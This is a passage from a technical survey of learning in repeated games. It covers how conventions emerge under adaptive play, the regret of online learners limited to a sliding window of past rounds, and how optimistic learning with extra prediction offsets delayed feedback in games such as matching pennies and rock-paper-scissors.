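If nobody makes mistakes, the convention that emerges depends on the starting record and on luck. If each player instead ignores its sample with a small probability ε and picks an action at random, no convention is permanent, because enough mistakes close together can overturn it. Play keeps moving between conventions, and the share of time it spends at each one approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the start. A convention is stochastically stable if its share approaches a positive value as ε goes to zero. Estimating these limits by simulating smaller and smaller values of ε can be numerically unreliable, so Wicks and Greenwald (2005) devised an exact method in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*.

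In simple games the answer follows from counting mistakes. Bokrantz uses a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the share of Stag in a player's sample is p, the expected payoff is 4p from Stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from Hare, so Stag is better only if p is above 2/3. Let k = 10 and W = 30, which satisfies Young's bound. When everybody has been playing Stag, a player switches to Hare only if its sample contains at least four Hares. When everybody has been playing Hare, a player switches to Stag only if its sample contains at least seven Stags.

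Leaving the Stag convention therefore takes four mistakes by people in the same role within one window. People in the other role can then draw samples that contain all four and respond by playing Hare. Their responses enter the record, and Hare can take over without further mistakes. Leaving the Hare convention takes seven mistakes. The probability of leaving Stag is on the order of ε⁴ and that of leaving Hare ε⁷, so the ratio of time at Stag to time at Hare is on the order of ε³. As mistakes become rarer, people play Hare almost all the time, for half the payoff of Stag.

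Hare is the risk-dominant convention. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each player would lose 1 by deviating from Stag, for a product of 1, and 2 by deviating from Hare, for a product of 4. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action also does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. Hare gets 2.5 against such an opponent and Stag gets 2. A player with a mixed sample faces a similar gamble, which determines how easily a convention breaks.

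Young proved that in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, only a risk-dominant one can be stochastically stable. The samples must be large enough that one convention takes more whole mistakes to overturn than the other. When agents sample only one past play (k = 1), a single mistake can overturn either convention. Young's result does not hold in general for larger games. Holdahl and van den Nouweland found that the degree of sampling does not affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

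Sometimes the convention with the higher payoff is also risk-dominant. Wicks and Greenwald discuss a game in which two players each choose a keyboard layout. They get 5 each if both choose Dvorak, 4 each if both choose QWERTY and nothing if they differ. With k = 10, it takes five mistakes to leave QWERTY and six to leave Dvorak, so play favours Dvorak in the long run.

These counts assume that all mistakes are equally likely. In Ille, *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, error rates and sample sizes vary with how much a player stands to lose. The prediction stays the same if the payoffs have a certain symmetry or if only relative losses matter, but otherwise it may change.

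### When recent rounds count for more

Young's convergence result only requires every round in the window to have some chance of being sampled, so players can moderately favour recent rounds and still settle on a convention. The outcome changes more if players may draw the same round several times, as in a model by Hurkens (1995) that Bokrantz describes. Players can then count one mistake repeatedly, so a single mistake may be enough to move play from Stag to Hare or back. Both conventions then keep a positive share of time as mistakes become rare, so risk dominance no longer determines which convention is stochastically stable.

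Aurell and Karreskog combine repeated draws with a preference for recent rounds, and they drop the fixed window. Their players draw k times from the entire history. Each draw picks the round from τ rounds ago with probability (1 − β)βᵗ⁻¹, where t stands for τ and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the latest round has a 10% chance on each draw, and the latest ten rounds together have 65%. The chance p of drawing a particular action then follows a simple rule:

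p ← βp + (1 − β) × (1 if somebody in that role just played the action, otherwise 0)

This is the same arithmetic as a Q-learning estimate with a constant learning rate of 1 − β. The players need to remember only one number per action, not the order of past rounds.

In the stag hunt, a single recent mistake can change the next person's choice. Suppose everybody has played Stag for a long time and somebody then plays Hare by mistake. With β = 0.9 and k = 10, the next person in the other role has a 1.3% chance of drawing at least four Hares and so replying with Hare. In Young's model this probability would be zero. After a long run of Hares, the chance that a single Stag gets a Stag in reply is only about 9 in a million, so a mistake is far more likely to start a move towards Hare than towards Stag.

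Aurell and Karreskog prove that play has a unique long-run distribution. As mistakes become rare, this distribution concentrates on sets of actions that contain all the best replies to themselves and no smaller set of the same kind. A strict equilibrium is such a set, and in matching pennies the only such set contains every action. In generic games where these sets have at most two actions per player, play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed. A fixed window of recent rounds handles mixed equilibria badly because the next play depends heavily on the order of the rounds in the window. They regard the resulting behaviour as an artefact of the model.

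### Whether the long run arrives in time

The usual objection to stochastic stability is that play may take far too long to reach the predicted long-run behavior. Suppose the record in the stag hunt is all Stag except for mistakes, which make up 1% of entries. A sample of ten contains at least four Hares, enough to make a player switch, about once in 500,000 draws. If the sample size k is 100, a player needs to see at least 34 Hares, which has a probability of about 3 in 10⁴². The prediction is sharp only when mistakes are rare, but rarer mistakes mean a longer wait. With samples of ten, halving the mistake rate ε makes leaving Stag take about 16 times as long.

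Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, respond that mistakes need not be that rare. People in their model see the current choices of the whole population or a random sample of it, so the limit is on the number of people they see rather than the number of rounds. Two people who both use the old option each get a payoff of 1, two who both use the new one each get 1 + α, and a mismatch gives 0. People choose the better option most of the time, and errors that lose more payoff are less likely. The error rate is the probability of choosing the new option when everybody else uses the old one.

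If the error rate is above about 12%, any advantage α > 0 is enough for a majority to adopt the new option within a time that does not grow with the population. At an error rate of 5%, Kreindler and Young's bound guarantees this if the new option's payoff is about 80% higher. Below a critical error rate that depends on α, the time to majority adoption grows exponentially with the population. At an error rate of about 5%, fast adoption takes roughly 20 to 50 decisions per person.

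An error rate of 12% is high for a theory about rare mistakes. But Kreindler and Young point out that the errors can also represent stable differences in taste, and it is more plausible that one person in eight would prefer the new option for private reasons. In their game, a player whose choice isn't matched gets nothing, so the option with the higher payoff is always risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the risk-dominant option has the lower payoff, so faster selection would bring people to the worse convention sooner.

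Change can also be fast if people respond only to their neighbours. Kreindler and Young review work by Ellison (1993), who placed people on a ring. A few mistakes can convert a small group, whose members then reinforce one another's choices. The same thing happens elsewhere on the ring, so the wait for change does not depend on the size of the population. Later work found that change tends to be slower in highly connected networks, whereas more connections speed up the spread of disease.

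Sandholm's *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium* (2000) shows that when people respond to small samples, a population can reach the risk-dominant convention without anyone making mistakes. One person at a time looks at k randomly chosen members of the current population and plays a best reply to them. With k = 2 in the stag hunt, one Hare in the sample is enough to make Hare the best reply. If a share x of the population plays Hare, the person revising chooses Hare with probability 1 − (1 − x)². At x = 5% this is 9.75%, so Hare nearly always spreads. From that start, a population of at least 381 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing to reach the risk-dominant convention, in which everyone plays Hare. Larger populations make failure less likely, whereas in models that rely on mistakes they can make the wait exponentially longer.

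This speed depends on small samples. In two-by-two coordination games in general, Sandholm's guarantee holds only for samples of two. With a sample of ten, a stag hunter needs to see four Hares before switching, so a population that starts with 5% Hares will usually return to Stag.

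## Running a learning algorithm on a sliding window

The players in adaptive play respond sensibly to their samples, but they have no guarantee of doing well if the others follow a different rule. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, looks for rules whose regret stays low against every possible sequence of the others' choices. Simple rules achieve this with a full record of past choices, but the obvious way of adapting them to a sliding window does not keep regret low.

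### Hedge and its guarantee

A learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds. It assigns a probability to each action, then learns the payoff, between 0 and 1, that each action would have given. A player in a repeated game can compute these payoffs if it knows its own payoff function and sees the other players' moves.

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is the standard rule for this problem. Freund and Schapire published it in 1997. It plays action i with probability

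pᵢ = exp(η Rᵢ) / Σ exp(η Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the total that action i would have earned so far, the sum runs over all actions j, and η is a learning rate. With η = 0.1 and two actions, an action that is 10 points ahead gets a probability of 73%, and one that is 30 points ahead gets 95%.

The guarantee follows from the sum of the weights exp(η Rᵢ), which starts at K. If Hedge expects to earn g in some round, the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds and total expected earnings of G, the sum is therefore at most K exp(ηG + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(ηR*), where R* is the total of the best single action. Taking logarithms gives

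R* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

With η = √(8 ln K / T), the right-hand side equals √(T ln K / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge ends at most 59 points behind the best action, or about 0.006 per round. This per-round bound shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### The least a window can cost

*Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2024) studies learners that can use only the last W rounds. This limit is sometimes unavoidable. For example, an organisation may have to delete data after a fixed period, and a language model can only use the text that fits in its context window.

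Any learner that sees only the last W rounds has regret per round of at least order √(log K / W), where K is the number of actions. The proof uses an adversary that alternates between two phases of W rounds each. In the first phase, payoffs are random and one action is better on average, by about 1/√W if there are two actions. The average of W random payoffs has a standard error of the same order, so the learner cannot reliably identify the better action in time and loses on the order of √(W log K) points. In the second phase, every action pays zero. The window then contains only zeros, so when the adversary repeats the first phase with the same better action, the learner has to identify it from scratch. A learner with a full record would identify it after a few repetitions.

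With a fixed window length W, regret per round does not go to zero however long the game lasts. Halving the minimum regret per round takes a window four times as long.

### Four phases that defeat the obvious method

The obvious method is to rerun Hedge from scratch each round, using only the last W rounds. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that its regret per round can stay above a fixed positive constant, however large W is. Their example has two actions, A and B, and lasts 3W rounds, or 900 rounds when W = 300. The score is A's total within the window minus B's, and the learner plays whichever action is ahead.

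| Rounds | Action that pays 1 | Score in the window | Learner plays | Learner earns | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | A | rises from 0 to 300 | A | 300 | 300 |
| 301–450 | B | falls from 300 to 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 451–500 | B | falls from 0 to −100 | B | 50 | 0 |
| 501–600 | A | stays at −100 | B | 0 | 100 |
| 601–900 | neither | rises to 100, then falls to 0 | B, then A | 0 | 0 |

From round 301, the score falls by two points a round, because a win for B enters the window while an old win for A drops out. In rounds 501 to 600, A wins again, but each new win replaces an old win for A, so the score does not change and the learner keeps choosing B. The last 300 rounds give no reward and clear the window so that the same sequence can start again.

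In total, the learner earns 350 and A earns 400. For any W, the learner earns 7W/6 and the best action earns 4W/3, a difference of W/6 over 3W rounds, or 1/18 a round. (The last line of the paper's proof has W/18, a misprint for W/6.) Hedge does not switch actions quite as sharply as in the table, but the resulting error becomes negligible as W grows. A longer window does not help because the adversary can stretch the phases to match.

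Hedge with a full record would do well here. A has won 300 rounds and B 200 by round 500, so A never loses the lead and the learner stays on it. The proof of Hedge's guarantee relies on weights that change only when new payoffs arrive. With a window, the weights also change when old payoffs drop out, so the proof no longer works.

The same failure affects every "mean-based" rule, meaning one that almost always plays an action whose total payoff is clearly ahead. Most standard learning rules are mean-based. Zapechelnyuk had proved a similar result in 2008 for a narrower class of rules, but with an adversary who adapts to the learner, whereas the payoffs in the four-phase example are fixed before play begins.

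### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to restart Hedge from scratch every W rounds. Within each block of W rounds, Hedge does almost as well as the best action for that block, and so almost as well as any fixed action. Its regret per round is therefore at most of order √(log K / W), which matches the lower bound. In the four-phase example, a learner that restarts after rounds 300 and 600 earns about 500. It begins round 301 with no memory of A's wins, switches to B at once and collects all 200 of B's points. It outperforms the best single action, so its regret is negative.

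Restarting has drawbacks. The learner needs a clock, so its rule is not stationary in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. The learner also plays badly just after every restart, even if its environment has not changed.

The second repair does not need a clock. In each round, the learner draws a random number m between 1 and W and plays what Hedge would recommend after seeing only the last m rounds. This is equivalent to running W restarting learners whose restarts fall in different rounds and following one of them at random each time. All of them have low regret, so their average does too, and the bound is the same as for restarting. Averaging all W recommendations instead of drawing one takes more computation. In the four-phase example, this method earns about 460 if each recommendation is the action that is ahead.

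### Why the order of the rounds matters

Hedge uses only payoff totals, so it ignores the order in which payoffs arrived. This does no harm with a full record, but Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that with a window, no stationary rule that ignores order can have low regret.

Suppose that A has payoff 1 in 40% of the rounds in a window, B has payoff 1 in the rest, and this sequence of W rounds repeats forever. Every window then contains the same payoffs in a different order, so a rule that ignores order must play A with the same probability p in every round. Its regret is 0.2p per round, which is low only if p is close to zero. The same argument applies to any other clear majority, so a rule that ignores order and does well on these repeating sequences must almost always play the action with the higher total payoff in the window. Such a rule does badly on the four-phase example.

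Random starting points avoid this problem by favouring recent rounds. The latest round counts for every value of m, while the oldest round in the window counts only if m = W. Adaptive play samples uniformly from the window, so it ignores order and cannot have low regret against every sequence. This does not contradict Young's convergence theorem, which applies when all players follow the same rule.

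Schneider and Vodrahalli also ran simulations with 1,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. In the first, one action's average payoff rose and fell with a period of between 50 and 500 rounds, while the other's payoff was a coin flip. Learners with a window of 150 rounds had much lower regret than learners with a full record. The second simulation was the four-phase example with W equal to a third of the rounds. Hedge on the window ended with a regret of about W/6, Hedge with a full record ended near zero, and both repairs had clearly negative regret. These are two small artificial settings, and there is not yet a theory of how much a window helps when payoffs drift. But the results suggest that a learner with a full record can sometimes do better by using only a window.

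### Windows, delays and other gaps together

*Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (Gatmiry and Schneider, 2024) generalizes the sliding window. In each round t, the learner sees the results of a set of earlier rounds that depends on t, and it knows these sets in advance. Special cases include windows, delays, and batches, where results arrive only when a whole group of rounds is over.

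Running Hedge on all visible rounds fails in general, because it already fails for sliding windows. Gatmiry and Schneider instead use "orders", sequences of rounds in which the learner in each round can see all the earlier rounds in the sequence. Hedge's guarantee therefore applies within each order, and their algorithm runs a separate copy of Hedge on each. If a round belongs to several orders, the algorithm divides its payoff among them and mixes the copies' recommendations in the same proportions. The total regret is then at most the sum of the copies' regrets, and the algorithm chooses the division that minimizes this bound.

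This makes it easy to compare a window with a delay. An order of n rounds contributes regret proportional to √n:

- With a window, the T rounds split into T/W blocks of W rounds, as in the restarting method. The total is proportional to (T/W) × √W = T/√W, or 1/√W a round.
- With a delay of d, rounds that are d + 1 apart form an order. There are d + 1 such orders of T/(d + 1) rounds each, for a total proportional to √((d + 1)T), or √((d + 1)/T) a round.

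A delay of three rounds therefore doubles the regret bound, but the regret per round still goes to zero as the game gets longer, whereas with a window it does not. Gatmiry and Schneider prove that both results are the best possible up to a constant factor. These are worst-case bounds, and a delay can also cause particular harm to optimistic updates, which use the last round as a forecast of the next.

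If the learner has both limits, the longest orders contain roughly W/(d + 1) rounds. With W = 100 and d = 3, the longest order has 26 rounds, compared with 101 without the delay. The regret bound doubles, as if the window had shrunk to about 25 rounds, and this time the loss is permanent. Ignoring constants, the general theorem guarantees only that this bound is within a factor of about √(d + 1) (here 2) of the best possible. Gatmiry and Schneider conjecture that their algorithm is always within a constant factor of the best.

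Finding the best division can be slow, because the number of orders may grow exponentially with T. An efficient method exists when a learner who can see a past round can also see everything that was visible in that round. Delays and batches have this property, but sliding windows do not.

### Opponents who react

All these guarantees measure ordinary regret, which holds the others' moves fixed. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced in 2012, instead compares the player's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, including the opponent's reactions to it. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the payoff in round t if the player has chosen a₁ to aₜ. Then the two measures are

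ordinary regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Both maxima are over the player's actions a. Ordinary regret replaces only the latest choice in each round with a, while policy regret replaces the whole history.

Low policy regret can be incompatible with low ordinary regret, although it looks like the stricter goal. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, even for an opponent that remembers only two rounds. In their example, the player chooses between two actions, Keep and Take. If the player chose Keep in both of the previous two rounds, Keep gives a reward of 1/2 and Take gives 1. Otherwise both give 0.

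A player who always chooses Keep earns 1/2 a round, and no constant action earns more. But Take would have paid 1 in every round, given the actual history, so the player's ordinary regret is 1/2 a round. To bring it down, the player must choose Take almost every time it pays. Each Take makes the next two rounds worthless, so the player earns at most 1 every three rounds, and its policy regret is at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 a round. (The paper's main text describes a version in which a run of either action counts. That version does not work, because a player who cycles through A, A, B, B keeps both regrets low. The formal proof uses the version given here.)

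If the opponent's memory is short, the player can achieve low policy regret by dividing the rounds into blocks that are longer than that memory and playing one action throughout each block. With blocks of 20 rounds, Keep earns 9 or 10 points a block and Take earns at most 1, so Hedge learns to choose Keep when it treats each block as a single round. Using blocks makes learning slower. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret, since the opponent could punish one particular opening move forever.

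The conflict also disappears when both players use stable learning rules with low ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues call a rule stable if changing the opponent's last few moves has only a small total effect on its probabilities over the whole game. Hedge with a full record is stable because its learning rate shrinks as T grows. If one player deviates, the other barely reacts at first, so ordinary and policy regret are nearly the same. Hedge on a fixed window is generally not stable. Its learning rate must be set for W rather than T, so a few changed moves can shift its probabilities noticeably in every round, however long the game lasts.

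When two players both have low policy regret, their play approaches what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium, where neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action, given how the other would react. These equilibria include every outcome that players with low ordinary regret can reach, and some others.

### Adaptive opponents with better memories

Liu and colleagues, who used tit-for-tat to show how ordinary regret can penalise cooperation, object that policy regret compares the player only with constant actions, and that the stability condition excludes opponents who respond strongly to recent moves. Their June 2026 measure, repeated policy regret, compares the player with strategies that can react to history. They prove that this regret can stay low only if the comparison strategies change slowly and have imperfect memory, and the opponent's memory is also imperfect.

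A short memory window does not by itself make an opponent forgetful enough for the player to recover from a bad first move. Liu and colleagues show this by adding two opening moves, M1 and M2, to the opponent's options in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In round 2, the opponent copies the player's first move if it opened with M1 and plays the opposite if it opened with M2. From round 3 on, it repeats its own last move. The player must choose its first move without knowing which opening it faces, and the opponent can pick the opening that makes it more likely to defect forever. With the right first move, the player would have earned at least 3 points a round from then on, but it can expect at most 2.5.

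This opponent needs only a window of W = 1, because it repeats its decision from round 2 in every later round, so the decision never leaves the window. Hart and Mas-Colell's players could likewise preserve an equilibrium by continuing to play it.

Liu and colleagues therefore require an opponent's sensitivity to older rounds to fade exponentially. One of their algorithms limits this sensitivity so severely that, in a two-player game, an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.8 after one history must cooperate with probability at least 0.7 after every other history, which rules out anything like tit-for-tat. A second algorithm allows more responsive opponents, who may use a fixed window if they play every action with some minimum probability and change their strategies slowly. Tit-for-tat with occasional random moves meets these requirements, because the random moves eventually erase the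 effect of any early choice. However, the player must learn the opponent's full strategy after each round, including how it would have responded to other histories.

Computation and regret bounds also grow quickly with W. A two-player game with two actions per player has 4ᵂ possible windows, which is 64 for W = 3 and about a million for W = 10.

Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version of their measure that considers deviations in one round at a time, using a stag hunt with windows of one, two and three rounds. As in the previous section's game, Stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. Across 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, minimising this measure led both players to Stag more often. Adaptive play with rare mistakes favours Hare in this game, so the results suggest that players who take each other's reactions into account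 can escape the worse convention.

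## Rock-paper-scissors with delayed observations

Against a worst-case opponent, a delay of d rounds multiplies the regret bound of a learner like Hedge by about √(d + 1), and the regret per round still goes to zero. Delay is more harmful when two learners play each other in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A one-round delay can determine whether their strategies settle at the equilibrium or drift away from it.

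If both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they use in each round can cycle or even behave chaotically, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. For example, two Hedge players who cycle through paper, scissors and rock can look balanced on average, but an opponent who knew where they were in the cycle could beat them.

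### From a circle to a spiral

Matching pennies needs only two numbers to describe this motion. Let x be the amount by which the matcher's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, and let y be the same for the mismatcher. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. When y is positive, heads pays the matcher better, so x rises. When x is positive, tails pays the mismatcher better, so y falls. If both players adjust smoothly in proportion to these payoffs,

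x′ = ωy

y′ = −ωx

where x′ and y′ are the changes per round and ω is proportional to the learning rate. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(ωy) − 2y(ωx) = 0. The players therefore move around a circle at ω radians per round and never get closer to its centre.

Now suppose that each player responds to the other's strategy of d rounds ago, so that x′ = ωy(t − d) and y′ = −ωx(t − d). If d is short compared with a full turn, y(t − d) is about y − d·y′. Since y′ is about −ωx, this equals y + ωd·x. In the same way, x(t − d) is about x − ωd·y. Substituting both gives

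x′ ≈ ωy + ω²d·x

y′ ≈ −ωx + ω²d·y

The new terms push both players away from 1/2 in proportion to their distance from it. The circle becomes an outward spiral whose radius grows at a rate of ω²d per round. If the matcher favours heads, the mismatcher is moving towards tails, so the matcher's delayed observations show more heads than the mismatcher now plays. The matcher then moves further towards heads than it would with current observations.

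Learning in separate rounds adds a little more growth, because each step runs along the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. This multiplies the radius by √(1 + ω²), or about 1 + ω²/2. The total growth rate is therefore about ω²(d + 1/2), so play spirals outwards slowly even without a delay.

### Predicting the next round

Optimistic learning corrects this by treating the latest observation as a forecast. Optimistic Hedge uses the usual formula but counts the latest payoffs twice. More generally, a player can add them h extra times:

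pᵢ = exp(η(Rᵢ + h rᵢ)) / Σ exp(η(Rⱼ + h rⱼ))

Here rᵢ is what action i would have earned in the latest round the player has seen, Rᵢ is the total up to and including that round, and h is the optimistic weight, which is 1 in ordinary optimism. Each round, Rᵢ + h rᵢ grows by the latest payoff plus h times its change from the previous round, which extrapolates the payoff linearly h rounds ahead. If an action's payoff has just risen from 0.2 to 0.3, a player with h = 4 acts as if it were 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7.

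In the spiral equations, the matcher now responds to y(t − d) + h·y′(t − d), which is about y + ω(d − h)x. The same substitution as before gives a growth rate of ω²(d − h). Looking ahead by exactly d rounds cancels the delay, so play follows the circle again. To move inwards, the players must look ahead by more than d rounds (h > d), so that they respond to the opponent's predicted future play.

With separate rounds, the rate is about ω²(d − h + 1/2). Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) prove this in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* for a version of matching pennies in which strategies can be any numbers, not just probabilities. In their game ω is twice the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a full turn in about 314 rounds. The formula then implies these changes in the distance from equilibrium over one turn:

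| Delay d | No optimism (h = 0) | Ordinary optimism (h = 1) | h = d + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6% | −6% | −6% |
| 1 | +21% | +6% | −6% |
| 4 | +76% | +55% | −6% |

With a delay of one round, ordinary optimism does exactly as badly as no optimism without a delay.

### Four runs of rock-paper-scissors

Fujimoto and colleagues also simulated a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors, in which beating paper with scissors earns 2 points and the other wins earn 1. At equilibrium, both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The simulation used a learning rate of 0.1 and a delay of four rounds. Strategies had to be valid probabilities, so the simulation also tests whether the result holds outside the idealised game.

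Play moved away from equilibrium with optimistic weights of 3 and 4, and converged with 5 and 6. It diverged faster with 3 than with 4, and converged faster with 6 than with 5. This is the pattern that the formula predicts. Linearising the weighted game near its equilibrium gives ω ≈ 0.07, and solving the resulting recurrence gives approximate speeds:

| Optimistic weight h | d − h + 1/2 | Distance from equilibrium |
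|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 | doubles every 80 rounds |
| 4 | +0.5 | doubles every 170 rounds |
| 5 | −0.5 | halves every 480 rounds |
| 6 | −1.5 | halves every 85 rounds |

The formula gives equal and opposite speeds at 4 and 5, but the actual speeds differ in size because the players move almost 0.3 radians during the delay, and a straight line is not a very accurate forecast over that distance. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this error can matter in matching pennies, where even a weight of 35 left regret high with a delay of 30 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01. The players turn 0.6 radians during that delay. A smaller learning rate would shorten the distance they have to forecast.

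### Why ordinary optimism fails, and what fixes it

Counting the missing rounds also explains the threshold. With d = 3, a player choosing for round 101 has not yet seen the payoffs of rounds 98, 99 and 100. Ordinary optimism adds one extra copy of the latest known payoffs, those of round 97, which only fills in for round 98. The player needs four extra copies, or d + 1 in general, to cover the three missing rounds and round 101 itself.

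This rule also restores low regret. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if every player uses h = d + 1 and a suitable learning rate, the sum of the players' regrets stays below a constant proportional to

λ = (d + 1)(d + 2)/2

however many rounds they play. λ adds up the ages of the forecasts. With d = 3, the copies of round 97 are one, two, three and four rounds out of date for the rounds they replace, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The learning rate must be ten times smaller than without a delay, and the bound on regret is ten times larger.

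With ordinary optimism and any delay of at least one round, total regret in the idealised matching pennies game grows at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. This matters for equilibrium because, in a two-player zero-sum game, total regret divided by T equals the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. That gain therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√T, whereas it would shrink like 1/T if total regret stayed constant.

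The regret theorem covers games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. For zero-sum games, and for networks of two-player games whose payoffs sum to zero, Fujimoto and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence when h = d + 1. This theorem allows a learning rate of about 0.0035 in the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, roughly 28 times smaller than the one that worked in the simulation, so its condition is very conservative.

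These results assume that all players use the same rule and that the delay is fixed and known to everyone. Each player must also learn what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' probabilities. Players normally see much less. In rock-paper-scissors, a player sees that the opponent chose rock, not that the opponent had a 40% chance of choosing it.

### How quickly play settles

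The convergence theorem gives no speed. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) supply one in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, for two-player zero-sum games in which strategies can be any vectors, the payoff matrix is square and invertible, and the delay is fixed and known. In this setting, the distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the players use the minimum weight, h = d + 1, or look about half as far ahead again, with h = 3d/2 + 1:

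| | h = d + 1 | h = 3d/2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halve the distance, proved upper bound | order d⁵ | order d² log d |
| Time to halve the distance, simulations | order d³ | order d |
| Best learning rate, simulations | order d^(−3/2) | order 1/d |

The spiral formula explains the simulated speeds. The distance shrinks at a rate of about ω²(h − d − 1/2) per round, and ω is proportional to the learning rate. With the minimum weight, the factor in parentheses is always 1/2 and ω is of order d^(−3/2), so the rate is of order d⁻³. With the larger weight, the factor is about d/2 and ω is of order 1/d, so the rate is of order 1/d. Looking further ahead increases the rate because it strengthens the inward pull and allows a larger learning rate.

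In simulations, doubling a long delay made learning about eight times slower with the minimum weight but only twice as slow with the larger one. The simulations used matching pennies with delays from 2 to 80 rounds. The theorem does not cover this game because its payoff matrix is not invertible. Ten random games with five actions per player gave similar results. The large gap between the proved and simulated speeds suggests that the proofs are loose, and Fujimoto and colleagues leave closing the gap as an open problem.

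### Games that pull players inwards

Without delay, matching pennies pulls players neither towards the equilibrium nor away from it, so even a slight outward push from delay makes play spiral away. Some other games pull players inward. If each player also drifts back towards the middle at a rate τ, the growth rate in the spiral equations becomes ω²d − τ, and play converges if τ is larger than ω²d.

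Earlier work on delays could prove convergence without extra prediction because it studied games that satisfy a stability condition. *Countering Feedback Delays in Multi-Agent Learning* (Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2017) covers a broad class of games with λ-variational stability, which roughly requires the players' incentives, taken together, to point towards the equilibrium from everywhere else. In these games, a standard learning method called online mirror descent, of which Hedge is a special case, converges if all players have the same bounded delays. A variant that reuses old information converges even if the delays differ between players and grow without limit. Matching pennies fails the condition because its incentives point at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium.

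A bonus for randomising can also create an inward pull. In *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-Agent Games* (2023), players who earn this bonus approach a quantal response equilibrium, where better actions are more likely but no action is certain. Optimistic Hedge with this bonus still converges exponentially under random delays, but only at smaller learning rates and noticeably more slowly. This is probably because, in the spiral equations, ω and τ shrink in proportion to the learning rate but ω² shrinks faster, so the inward pull dominates once the rate is small enough. However, the players reach an equilibrium of the modified game, which generally differs from that of the original.

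### Unpredictable delays and hostile opponents

Real delays vary. An advertiser may learn about one sale in a minute and another after a week. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) handles this by having each agent add up whatever feedback has arrived from anywhere in the system and adapt its learning rate. The agents do not need to coordinate or share a clock, because the method uses only the information available at each decision, not the length of each delay.

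Players can get the fast regret rates of optimistic learning without extra prediction by dividing the rounds among d + 1 interleaved copies of the algorithm, as Gatmiry and Schneider do for delays. No copy then experiences a delay. Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito (2026) use this approach in *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback* to obtain regret of order d + 1, up to logarithmic factors, in two-player zero-sum games. They also prove that no method can do better than order d + 1. Fujimoto and colleagues' 2025 bound grows with d², but their method stores only one learner instead of d + 1. Interleaving also requires both players to know d and follow the same schedule.

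Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, remove the need to know the delays. Their algorithm has two guarantees:

- If both players use it, each player's regret is at most of order σ + 1, where σ is the largest number of earlier rounds whose results are missing at any one time.
- If the opponent does anything else, including trying to cause as much regret as possible, the player's regret is at most of order √(T + D), where D is the sum of all delays.

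The player does not need to know which kind of opponent it faces. With a fixed delay, σ equals d, and the bound against a hostile opponent grows as √((d + 1)T), like Gatmiry and Schneider's. One very late result does little harm. If one of 10,000 results arrives 1,000 rounds late and the rest arrive on time, σ is only 1 and √(T + D) rises from 100 to about 105.

An optimistic learner normally balances its forecast against a penalty for moving away from its previous strategy. Without a delay, this penalty is enough to offset the forecast's error. But the error from a late result depends on how far the learner has moved since the round the result came from. Esposito and colleagues' algorithm therefore also penalises moving away from the older strategies whose results have just arrived. It limits the total weight that any old strategy can have in later penalties, so that the penalties do not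 accumulate.

These guarantees require smooth payoffs, a bounded set of strategies, and players who know limits on how steep the payoffs are and how quickly they change. As in Fujimoto and colleagues' theorems, the players must receive full payoff information. Both must also receive each round's information at the same time. If their delays differ, the fast rate requires them to tell each other which rounds' results have arrived and to wait until both have them. Without this communication, a player keeps only the guarantee against hostile opponents. The fast guarantee covers regret and average strategies, so it does not prove that the strategies the players actually use will settle.

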